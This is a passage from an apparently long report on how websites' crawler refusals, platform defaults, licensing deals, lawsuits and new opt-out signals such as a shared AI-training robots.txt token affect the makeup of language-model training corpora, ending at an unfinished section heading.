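Reputable publishers seem to follow the news about crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after press reports that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given its crawler partial access banned it completely. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that operators of misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical skill or desire to do the same. Some clearly choose to let crawlers in. Liu and colleagues found popular right-wing misinformation sites among those that expressly invite GPTBot, perhaps because their operators want models to learn from their content.

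Besides using robots.txt, a site can block a crawler by returning an error instead of the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's home page several times, changing only the name their software gave. When it called itself ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked it. When it used the name "anthropic-ai", the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. So misinformation sites are less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, and the gap between the two groups is narrower. Many of these sites may have security software that blocks unfamiliar programs, in which case the blocking doesn't reflect a view on AI. A site might also treat the real ClaudeBot differently from another program using its name.

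Outright blocking is common on popular sites. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites refused requests under each of Anthropic's two supposed crawler names. Only 2% of those sites also listed the names in robots.txt, so studies based only on robots.txt miss nearly all of them.

### What refusals do to a corpus

Suppose a crawler that obeys robots.txt visits 100 news outlets with equal amounts of text, of which 50 are neutral, 25 lean left and 25 lean right. If a group starts with a share *w* of the text and a fraction *b* of its outlets refuse, its share of the remaining text is

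$$w'_i = \frac{w_i\,(1-b_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(1-b_j)}$$

The refusal rates below are the ones that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot.

| Outlets | Number | Refuse GPTBot | Remaining | Share of remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 58.0% | 21.0 | 32% |
| Left-leaning | 25 | 19.6% | 20.1 | 31% |
| Right-leaning | 25 | 4.1% | 24.0 | 37% |

The crawler can fetch about a third less text, and right-leaning outlets, which had supplied a quarter of the total, become the largest group without publishing anything extra. In the formula at the start of this report, only *f*, the share of open text that crawlers may fetch, has changed.

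A developer could restore the original balance by raising *r*, the number of times the model reads each text. For each time it reads the right-leaning text, the model would need to read the remaining neutral text about 2.3 times and the left-leaning text about 1.2 times. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling in roughly this way. But the repeated neutral articles would all come from the 21 neutral outlets that allow crawling, and those outlets may differ from the 29 that don't.

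The changes in actual training text are smaller than in the example. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb text from 2020 with text from 2025. Text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. Hyperpartisan right-wing text rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and hyperpartisan left-wing text from 18.9% to 22.4%. The hyperpartisan figures are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, since they seem too large to be shares of all of FineWeb. If so, the right-wing share grew by about 28%, compared with 47% in the example.

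The size of the change is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures. In the results section, right-wing text grows by 28.8% and left-wing text by 18.6%. In the discussion section, the figures are 43.5% for the right and 54.6% for the left, so the faster-growing side also differs. The discussion compares the periods before and after 2023 rather than 2020 and 2025, which may explain part of the difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the growth. Partisan sites may have published more, and Common Crawl's selection of sites changes from one crawl to the next.

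The measure based on Twitter audiences gives a smaller change still, with partisan sites rising from 27.7% of tokens to 31.0%. Refusals alone would produce a similar rise, to about 30.4%, if all sites were the same size and the ones that bar GPTBot were removed. The shift is smaller than in the example because most of these sites are not news outlets, and refusal rates differ less among them.

A whole corpus changes less than a single crawl partly because refusals don't remove the copies collected in earlier crawls. Suppose a developer combines ten crawls of the 100 outlets, eight from before the refusals and two from after. Neutral outlets then supply 47.5% of the text, left-leaning outlets 25.8% and right-leaning outlets 26.7%, which is close to the original balance. FineWeb combines 96 crawls in much the same way.

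Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much of this older text remains by sampling pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu. More than 20% of the sampled tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred CCBot from those same pages. To respect sites' current wishes, a developer would have to check each page's address against the site's current robots.txt file and delete the text of any page that is now barred.

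Republishing articles weakens refusals further. A robots.txt file covers only the site it belongs to, and *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls it a leaky solution because it stops only direct scraping. If a local newspaper bars every AI crawler but lets a partner site carry its flood report, a crawler can collect the report there. If the partner has a different political rating, a study like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's would count the report under the partner's rating.

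Old copies don't include news published after an outlet began refusing crawlers, though. A model can learn about the events of 2019 from nearly all the outlets that covered them, but for the events of 2025, a corpus made only from permitted crawling depends much more on outlets that didn't refuse, unless the developer pays for other sources. The imbalance in the example is therefore most likely to affect a model's knowledge of recent politics.

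There is no sign so far that refusals have made web text less educational. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from each FineWeb crawl since 2015 with the classifier that selects text for FineWeb-Edu. Passages that scored high enough for inclusion contained an average of 8.3% of the tokens before 2022 and 9.7% since then. But the later period begins more than a year before GPTBot's launch, so it includes crawls from both before and after the refusals. The classifier also gives higher scores to school-level knowledge and an encyclopaedic style, so its scores would hardly change if inaccurate news reports replaced accurate ones.

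### Platforms that refuse for their customers

Many small websites run on platforms that write the robots.txt file for them, so a refusal may not be the owner's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, tried to find out who makes that decision. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on Common Crawl's recent lists, about 3.4 million working sites. He compared their robots.txt files with the platforms' templates and looked for identical files on different sites.

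Of the sites, 1.3% refused AI training, ranging by country from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These rates are much lower than those for the million most visited sites because most websites are small. In each country, sites on a popularity ranking refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that earlier studies had concentrated on publishers, popular domains or the sources of training corpora.

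Most of the Czech refusals come from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines but refuses AI training. Owners can change the setting, but about 60% of the Czech shops that Lawenda identified carry the line. The line accounts for 78% of Czech refusals on the list and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%, similar to the rates in neighbouring countries.

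| Platform | Refusal setting | Sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the owner selects it | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner selects it | 0.2% |

The default matters far more than any difference between the countries' laws, but owners who leave it in place may still object to AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, nearly all of whom wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most were on platforms that don't let the owner edit the file. Squarespace offers a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists on Squarespace had pressed it.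 That is far more than the 0.2% Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general, but far less than the survey would suggest.

Defaults can therefore misrepresent what site owners want. A shop owner on Shoptet may refuse AI training without knowing it, and an artist on another platform may object strongly but have no way to refuse. Whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision under EU copyright law is still unsettled.

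Shoptet's line also affects crawling less than an ordinary ban, because it covers how others may use the text but doesn't bar CCBot. The shops can still appear in Common Crawl's archive, and a developer who uses the archive has to look up the line and remove the text. Cloudflare's managed file does bar CCBot, so pages from sites that use it never enter the archive.

Because CCBot doesn't crawl sites that bar it, Common Crawl's lists undercount refusals. Lawenda measured the gap in Slovakia, where the registry publishes every domain name. In a random sample of 10,000 domains, 4.3% of the working sites refused AI training, compared with 2.9% of the sites on Common Crawl's list, so the list misses about a third of the refusals. Nearly all of the difference comes from sites that bar CCBot. Refusals that don't name it were about as common on the list as off it.

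The missing sites also affect the estimate of who decides to refuse crawlers. Platform defaults account for 71% of refusals on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where files written for a single site account for 47%. Shoptet appears dominant partly because the list covers sites that CCBot can visit. The same may be true in the other four countries, where Lawenda had no complete list of domains for comparison.

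### Which crawlers obey

These refusals affect training only if crawlers obey them. Two groups of researchers tested whether crawlers do, using websites the researchers controlled. Liu and colleagues set up two small sites that barred AI crawlers, then recorded visits for six months from September 2024. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt file of a busy university website every two weeks, moving from almost no restrictions to a ban on most bots.

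For the full ban, Kim and colleagues measured the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it could still fetch without breaking the rules. A fully compliant bot scores 100%.

| Crawler | Operator | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Obeyed | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Obeyed | 100% |
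| CCBot | Common Crawl | Obeyed | No result |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Obeyed | No result |
| Applebot | Apple | Obeyed | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Did not visit | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Disobeyed | 3% |

The crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed robots.txt, as their operators promise, at least under a full ban. Bytespider, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read robots.txt on one of the sites run by Liu and colleagues and fetched pages anyway. In Lawenda's Slovak data, sites that bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, made up 2.75% of the working sites missing from Common Crawl's list but only 0.35% of those on it, which is further evidence that CCBot generally obeys.

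The two studies report different results for Applebot. Kim and colleagues identified bots by their self-reported names, and found signs that some programs use the name of a well-behaved crawler to get past restrictions. Such impersonation may explain Applebot's low score, but so may a difference between the two tests, such as how soon Applebot read the new file.

Some crawlers obeyed partial restrictions less often than full bans. When the university's robots.txt file allowed access to only one folder, 31% of GPTBot's requests complied. Bots may also follow an old copy of the file for a while after a site owner adds a rule. On three of the university's other sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked robots.txt at least once a week.

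Neither study could test crawlers that hide their identity. Programs that load pages through an automated browser, many of them probably scrapers, scored 1% under the full ban. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much training text comes from such programs, or from firms that scrape websites and sell the results.

A chatbot's answers can also draw on a page that was kept out of its training data. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting bot different invented details, such as a person's home town. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a detail that only one bot had received, its answer must have drawn on that bot's copy. Several chatbots gave details that the sites had shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had indexed a page, adding a robots.txt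 ban or taking the site offline usually failed to keep the content out of the answers.

Chatbots that look up pages for a user are also less likely to check robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested 23 outside services that fetch web pages for apps inside ChatGPT, and 20 never requested the file. ChatGPT's own fetching crawler obeyed the file when they prompted it to visit a site. But in December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that this crawler would comply, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

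Looking up a page doesn't train the model on it, but the text can still enter a training corpus later. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a user's conversation may contain material from a site that barred GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. If the company then trains on its users' conversations without removing that material, the model learns from the site despite the block on GPTBot.

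## From 2023: lawsuits, licence deals and shared opt-out signals

A website can ask not to be crawled, but whoever runs the crawler can ignore the request unless the law or a contract makes it binding. In the European Union, a machine-readable opt-out can remove a developer's right to copy a page. US law has no equivalent rule, so courts decide afterwards whether the copying was fair use. Some publishers have sold access to one AI company and refused it to the others.

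### How EU law gives a refusal force

Under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, a machine-readable reservation takes an online work out of the text-and-data-mining exception. A developer who wants to train on the work then needs a licence or another exception.

The directive doesn't name a format for opt-outs. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled on a photo agency's terms of use, which banned automated copying in ordinary language. The court held that the ban was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Longpre and colleagues estimated that terms of service restrict 45% of C4. If other courts follow Hamburg, most of those terms would not have counted as opt-outs when developers built the older corpora. They may count for newer corpora, because language models can now read terms of service fairly easily.

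Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, explains that since August 2025 Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and in particular to "identify and comply with" reservations under the directive. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, but a preamble isn't binding by itself, and much of the training happens in the United States.

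A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions expressed in accordance with the Robots Exclusion Protocol". This makes obeying robots.txt a formal commitment for them, where it had been a courtesy. Most of the large American and European developers signed. Meta declined, although the Act's duty still applies to it. Because the promise is about crawlers, it does not clearly cover a developer who downloads an archive that someone else collected.

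Signatories also promise to follow other opt-out protocols once the industry and rights holders generally agree on them. The European Commission planned to publish a list of these protocols and, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, to review it at least every two years. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) describes the first workshop, held on 2 June 2026. De Champris (2026), writing from the technology industry's side in *Copyright & AI*, reports that the participants disagreed and that the Commission postponed the second workshop. He complains that the Commission excluded the industry's trade associations.

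De Champris considers all seven candidate protocols unfit. Some store the opt-out in the file itself, for example as metadata in a photograph, but he objects that people can alter this metadata and websites routinely strip it. Robots.txt applies to a web location rather than to the work itself. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, argues that owners therefore cannot opt out copies of their work that other people have posted.

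A public registry that recognised a work wherever it appeared would avoid both weaknesses. The Commission paid for a feasibility study, which, according to Out-Law News, found that technology that identifies content after it is shared, reformatted or renamed could help creators opt out. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, Creative Commons asks for both a registry and a standard. It complains that there is no agreed standard, that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected, and that people who want to comply struggle to determine a work's status.

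### What the training-data summaries reveal

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used and, for text they crawled themselves, list the domains that supplied the most content. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

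These summaries restore a little of the disclosure that ended around 2023, but they give much less detail than the GPT-3 paper did. Providers report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token corpus falls in the same band as one a thousand times smaller. The template doesn't call for mixture weights, so a reader can learn that a company collected a lot of text from a domain but not whether the model trained on it four times or not at all. The local newspaper with the flood report probably won't appear in the list, because it is unlikely to be among the largest tenth of domains.

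A lack of such evidence mattered in the first generative-AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google, alleging that it had used the publisher's articles to train the Gemini models and to answer questions in the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that the judges leave the two questions about training unanswered. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he reasoned that there is no proof that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publisher's right covers.

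Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training*, reads the opinion as placing training generally within the text-and-data-mining exception. The opinion doesn't bind the judges. If they take the same view, an owner's reservation will be the main legal way to keep an openly readable page out of a European training corpus, and its format will matter a great deal.

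Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts that publishers can refuse. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and writes that no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain. His criticism concerns chatbot answers more than training, but it also applies to any opt-out that makes a publisher less visible, as some of the newer signals do.

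### Three US lawsuits and three sources of text

The best-known US cases concern different ways of getting text, and so have different consequences for what developers can put in a corpus.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected for training Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. It covers past conduct and does not license future training.

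Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer may add a novel bought from a bookshop to a corpus, but risks damages for downloading the same novel from Bibliotik, the site behind Books3. That favours companies that can afford to buy and scan millions of books. Alsup approved the scanning partly because Anthropic destroyed each print copy and didn't distribute the digital one, so his reasoning doesn't help anyone who wants to publish a corpus.

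Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, although Meta had also taken its books from pirate sites. The thirteen authors lost because they had offered no real evidence that Meta's Llama models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. He treated the downloading as part of the training, whereas Alsup had treated it as a separate act. He also left open a claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other people while downloading them. Developers can't safely conclude from Meta's win that pirated books are acceptable, because authors with better evidence might have won over the same conduct.

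*New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, matters more for ordinary web text. The Times based part of its complaint on Common Crawl, noting that its site was the largest proprietary source in a filtered version of a 2019 crawl. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed its main copyright claims to go ahead. The two rulings on books don't settle these claims, because the Times put its articles online itself and a chatbot that answers news questions competes more directly with a newspaper than with a novel. A final ruling that training on web text needs permission would affect most American pretraining corpora, which consist largely of unlicensed pages.

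Stein hears the Times's case together with one that the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI. Ziff Davis argued that ignoring robots.txt amounted to breaking a technical lock, which US law forbids. Stein rejected the argument in December 2025 because the file is a request and doesn't control access. American publishers who want a barrier that the law protects therefore need something stronger, such as a password.

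### Access for one company at a time

A licence removes the legal doubt for the company that buys it. OpenAI signed licence deals with the Associated Press in July 2023 and, over the next year, with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others. Liu and colleagues found that many publishers that signed such deals then removed their rules against GPTBot, but often continued to bar other companies' crawlers.

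Reddit licensed its posts to Google in February 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI that May. That summer it changed its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers in general, and search engines without an agreement stopped showing recent posts. OpenAI had used Reddit's links and votes to select text for GPT-2 and GPT-3 when anyone could collect them for free. Stack Exchange also moved its regular public copies of all posts behind a login in 2024 and asked downloaders not to train language models on them, although the posts still carry an open licence.

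These deals can add text that a crawl would miss. A licensed archive may include paywalled articles, for which *o*, the share of text published openly, is zero. The publisher can also deliver its articles directly, so it no longer matters whether a crawler would have picked them.

Licensing could change the balance in the earlier example of 100 news outlets. Suppose one company buys licences from 20 of the 29 neutral outlets that refused its crawler.

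| Outlets | Before refusals | Open corpus after refusals | Corpus with 20 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 32% | 48% |
| Left-leaning | 25% | 31% | 24% |
| Right-leaning | 25% | 37% | 28% |

The company gets back nearly the original balance. Everyone who relies on permitted crawling keeps the skewed version, and reweighting can't give them the missing 20 outlets' articles. The number of licences is invented, and real deals depend more on a publisher's size and reputation than on its politics. But the direction of the effect seems likely, because AI companies mostly pay established outlets, which are also the ones that refuse crawlers most often.

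Licensing contracts are another cause of the gap between closed and open corpora. A company that licenses a newspaper's archive for training doesn't normally get the right to publish it, so the text can't appear in a public corpus such as FineWeb, where outsiders could examine it. The public corpora that researchers study may therefore differ more and more from the private ones used to train the leading models.

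Some deals add no text to a pretraining corpus. Many let a chatbot quote or summarise current articles, with or without the right to train on them. The Keyword mentions a Microsoft programme that pays publishers for contributing to Copilot's answers. If more of the money goes to programmes like this, licences will have less effect on what a model learns and more on what it can look up.

Several organisations are trying to automate the sale of access to smaller sites. Cloudflare has been testing a pay-per-crawl system that lets a site require payment before a crawler receives a page. Really Simple Licensing, a format backed mostly by American publishers, lets a site attach machine-readable prices and terms. Keller warns that such systems turn reading public pages into a transaction and favour organisations that can manage licences, payments and legal risk. A university group that runs a crawler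 but has no budget for licences would be able to collect far less.

### The demand that Common Crawl delete its copies

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US online publishers, had its lawyer send a cease-and-desist letter to Common Crawl, which runs a free web archive. In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that the trade body demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop collecting, keeping and sharing members' copyrighted or paywalled articles, and remove those already in its datasets. The trade body also questioned whether Common Crawl obeys opt-out instructions and deletes material when asked.

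Common Crawl's public list of opt-out requests includes the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Associated Press. One entry from another trade body covers more than 900 news sites. The dispute is about what happened after these requests.

Alex Reisner had raised the same doubts in the Atlantic in November 2025. He found articles in the archive whose publishers believed Common Crawl was removing them. He also explained how subscriber-only text gets into the archive. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser and then run code that hides it from people who haven't paid. CCBot doesn't run the code, so it saves the full text.

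Common Crawl replied at the time that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in to websites and uses no method designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because a crawler that ignores the code hiding an article hasn't bypassed an access control if the publisher has already sent it the article. Common Crawl's case on deletion is weaker. It told publishers that removal was under way, but its director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the archive's files are meant to be permanent. He also argued that publishers who didn't want their articles on the internet shouldn't have put them there, which fits his general view that machines may read whatever people may read.

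The publishers' demand is reasonable as a matter of their rights, but it comes too late to change models already trained on their articles. If Common Crawl did delete the articles, the companies that have already used them would lose very little, because C4, FineWeb and many private corpora contain their own copies. Newcomers would lose the text, and so would researchers who want to check what earlier models were trained on. Ending new collection would affect later corpora more, but many of the largest publishers already block CCBot.

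### Signals about use

Site owners use robots.txt to control what crawlers may fetch, and the newer signals to state how others may use a page once it is fetched. This is meant to let one crawler collect a page for several purposes, with each application checking whether the owner allows its particular use.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of websites, announced its Content Signals in September 2025 and submitted them the next month as a draft standard, IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that standardised robots.txt. An owner adds one line to the file:

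```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Any crawler may fetch the site and a search engine may list it, but the owner refuses AI training. A third signal, `ai-input`, covers the use of a page as material for an AI system's answer. This owner hasn't set it, which means they have expressed no preference. Cloudflare's accompanying text describes a refusal as a reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU directive, an attempt to give the line legal effect in Europe. Keller thinks the scheme could become the standard in practice, because Cloudflare can introduce it on many sites at once and can also block crawlers it considers badly behaved.

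The IETF has its own project, the AI Preferences working group, which started in January 2025 and divides the job between two drafts. One defines the uses and the other defines how to attach a preference to a page. Keller and Thomson (2025), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, list two uses in the version of December 2025. `train-ai` covers training or fine-tuning a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose one. `search` covers applications that direct people to the page, as long as they link to it and show only word-for-word excerpts. The second draft, which Illyes and Thomson edit, puts the preference in robots.txt or in the headers that a server sends along with each page. In the version of October 2025, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), the robots.txt form looks like this:

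```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A crawler that reads these lines should record "disallowed" for training and "unknown" for search. The drafters take no position on how to treat "unknown", so the default depends on each country's law and each company's policy. If a page has conflicting preferences, such as a yes in its header and a no in robots.txt, the refusal takes precedence.

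The IETF group had planned to finish by August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began to apply. Keller, who edits one of the drafts, describes three disputes that kept it from meeting that date. Publishers wanted a way to refuse the use of their pages in AI answers, which AI developers opposed. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing all AI uses, but search engine companies replied that search now depends on AI. And the group couldn't agree on a category broad enough to cover unforeseen uses. Some members feared that any standard would become a legal obligation through the EU's Code. By the end of the year the chairs had cut the vocabulary to the two uses above.

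The dispute about search is partly technical. Thomson (2025), in *aipref update*, explains that search engines train models to rank pages, so an owner who forbids all training may not get a proper ranking. The December draft therefore allows whatever training a search application needs. A newspaper that sets `train-ai=n, search=y` would still let a search company train a ranking model on its articles.

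In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed a different kind of signal, which lets an owner allow AI use on conditions, much as its licences allow copying on condition of credit. All four options require credit, and three add a second requirement: a contribution to the owner, a contribution to the wider commons, or that the resulting AI system be open. This suits Wikipedia's editors or a museum better than a flat refusal, because they may be happy for a model to learn from their text if its makers give something back. But compliance is hard to check, and a developer who relies on fair use or the EU exception can ignore these conditions as easily as a licence term.

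### One token for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared way to refuse training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted the specification to the IETF the same day and wrote that Anthropic had begun to implement it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

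```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use rather than a crawler. This owner refuses AI training on everything on the site except the press kit.

Kelley's draft has a practical advantage over `Content-Usage` and `Content-Signal` because it introduces no new kind of line. Existing software for reading robots.txt often skips lines it doesn't recognise, but it can already look up a group by name. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out two details that could surprise site owners. A general group marked with an asterisk doesn't match the token, so even a site that bars all crawlers has expressed no preference about training. No robots.txt file written before the announcement counts as a refusal under the new scheme, though companies' existing rules for their own crawlers stay in force.

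A site can use the token to refuse training while still letting crawlers copy its pages. Suppose the newspaper's file consists of the three lines above. GPTBot may still copy the flood report, since no rule bars it, but OpenAI is supposed to leave the report out of training once it supports the token. CCBot may also copy the report and publish it in Common Crawl's archive. A developer who downloads the archive then has to look up the newspaper's preference, because the report's text doesn't include it. To keep the report out of the archive, the newspaper needs a second group that bars CCBot by name. In terms of the five decisions that determine a page's influence, a crawler ban lowers *f*, the share that crawlers may fetch, whereas the token leaves *f* unchanged and relies on the developer to set *r*, the number of readings, to zero.

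The four companies don't start together, and they don't all mean the same thing by a refusal.

| Company | Start | Effect of refusing through the token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | No training; a separate setting covers grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | No training of future Gemini models, and no grounding in Gemini Apps or Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | No training of foundation models; existing crawler rules still apply |
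| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | No training |

Google will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, its older switch, which covers both training and grounding (giving a model retrieved pages to use while it answers). Sasson notes that Google documents no way to refuse one and allow the other. A newspaper that only wants to stay out of the training corpus will also drop out of the sources for Gemini's answers, unless it values that visibility enough to allow training.

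Microsoft lets site owners refuse AI training, AI search grounding or both "while remaining eligible for Bing search results", according to its announcement, quoted in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). On 1 March 2027, it will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as AI opt-outs. According to Sasson, Microsoft will disregard all such tags on a site as soon as it detects one new preference there, so an owner who updates a few pages first may unintentionally leave the rest without an opt-out.

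The token could greatly increase the number of refusals, because site owners no longer need to know the name of every company's crawler. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, sites that refused OpenAI held about twice as much of the text from C4's largest sources as sites that refused Anthropic. A shared token would have closed that gap if every site that barred OpenAI had used it. A platform such as Shoptet could also add the three lines for all its customers, and the refusals would then again reflect a default more than the owners' wishes.

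### Objections from publishers and the open web

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* states that the token is voluntary, and it is not a standard. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that Kelley submitted an individual draft, one of more than a thousand the IETF receives each year, while the working group had already adopted the two drafts described above. She thinks this may not matter, because the token will become the usual method, whatever the IETF decides, if the biggest companies read it and site owners use it.

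Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called this "the antithesis" of a standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). He also objects that the draft, as he reads it, permits training when a publisher states no preference. Koster chose the same default for crawlers in 1994, and the EU directive sets it for text and data mining, though sites get no visitors in return when their pages are used for training.

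Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to avoid Common Crawl or text bought from other firms' scrapers. This seems to be the most serious gap, since a page could still reach a corpus through someone else's copy even if its owner wrote the token correctly and all four companies' own crawlers respected it. Meta has not committed to the token.

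Owners will also find it harder to catch a company that breaks its word. Liu et al. and Kim et al. could test crawlers by watching which pages they requested. With a signal about use, a permitted request looks the same whether or not the text later goes into training. Thomson acknowledges that site operators have "no obvious way of checking" and calls such preferences an expression of trust. Abu-Fadel cites the analytics firm ScalePost, which found that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. That low share doesn't show disobedience, because a crawler can read the file once and apply it to thousands of pages.

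Cooper's main complaint is the lack of a search category. Google and Microsoft run nearly the whole web search market, and the IETF group had almost settled its definition of search, so the two companies could have offered owners a simple way to allow search and refuse training. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Google introduced a separate control for its AI search features as the UK's competition authority made such a control compulsory in June 2026. But owners set it in a Google account, not in robots.txt, and according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* it has no effect on training. A publisher who wants to refuse both AI search features and training therefore has to do so in two places.

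Advocates of an open web worry about the opposite risk, that owners will gain too much control. In the IETF discussions that Keller describes, public-interest groups warned that rules about AI answers could limit free expression by letting owners restrict uses of public text that copyright has never covered, such as summarising an article. Keller and Thomson's draft accordingly lists reasons that may justify ignoring a preference, including research, preservation, safety and accessibility. For example, a library could keep a historical collection usable, or an organisation could produce captions for deaf people. Publishers can reply that much of what AI companies do counts as "research".

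Tori Noble argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that new crawling standards would shut out researchers and startups while the largest companies pay. Her argument fits pay-per-crawl well, but it applies less to the token, which crawlers can obey without paying. The token also doesn't stop an archivist or a journalist from fetching a page, so it does less damage to the open web than the blanket blocks that many publishers now use. It would protect open access better if publishers trusted it enough to lift those blocks, but they have little reason to do that while the page can reach a corpus through another company's copy.

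## From 2024: models trained only on permitted text

Some developers avoid disputed text by training only on works whose owners permit it. They use two tests of permission. The licence test admits a work only if it is in the public domain or its owner has released it under an open licence. The opt-out test admits any openly readable page unless its owner has refused AI crawlers. The local newspaper's flood report probably fails the licence test, because few newspapers use open licences, but it passes the opt-out test as long as the newspaper's robots.txt file doesn't bar AI crawlers.

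A work can also pass the licence test and fail the opt-out test. Stack Exchange's users publish their posts under an open licence, and these posts make up 13.5% of the main training mix drawn from the Common Pile, the 2025 corpus of openly licensed and public-domain works. But the company that runs the site bars AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, so Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues removed its pages when they applied the opt-out test to a different corpus in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025).

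### Finding text with an open licence

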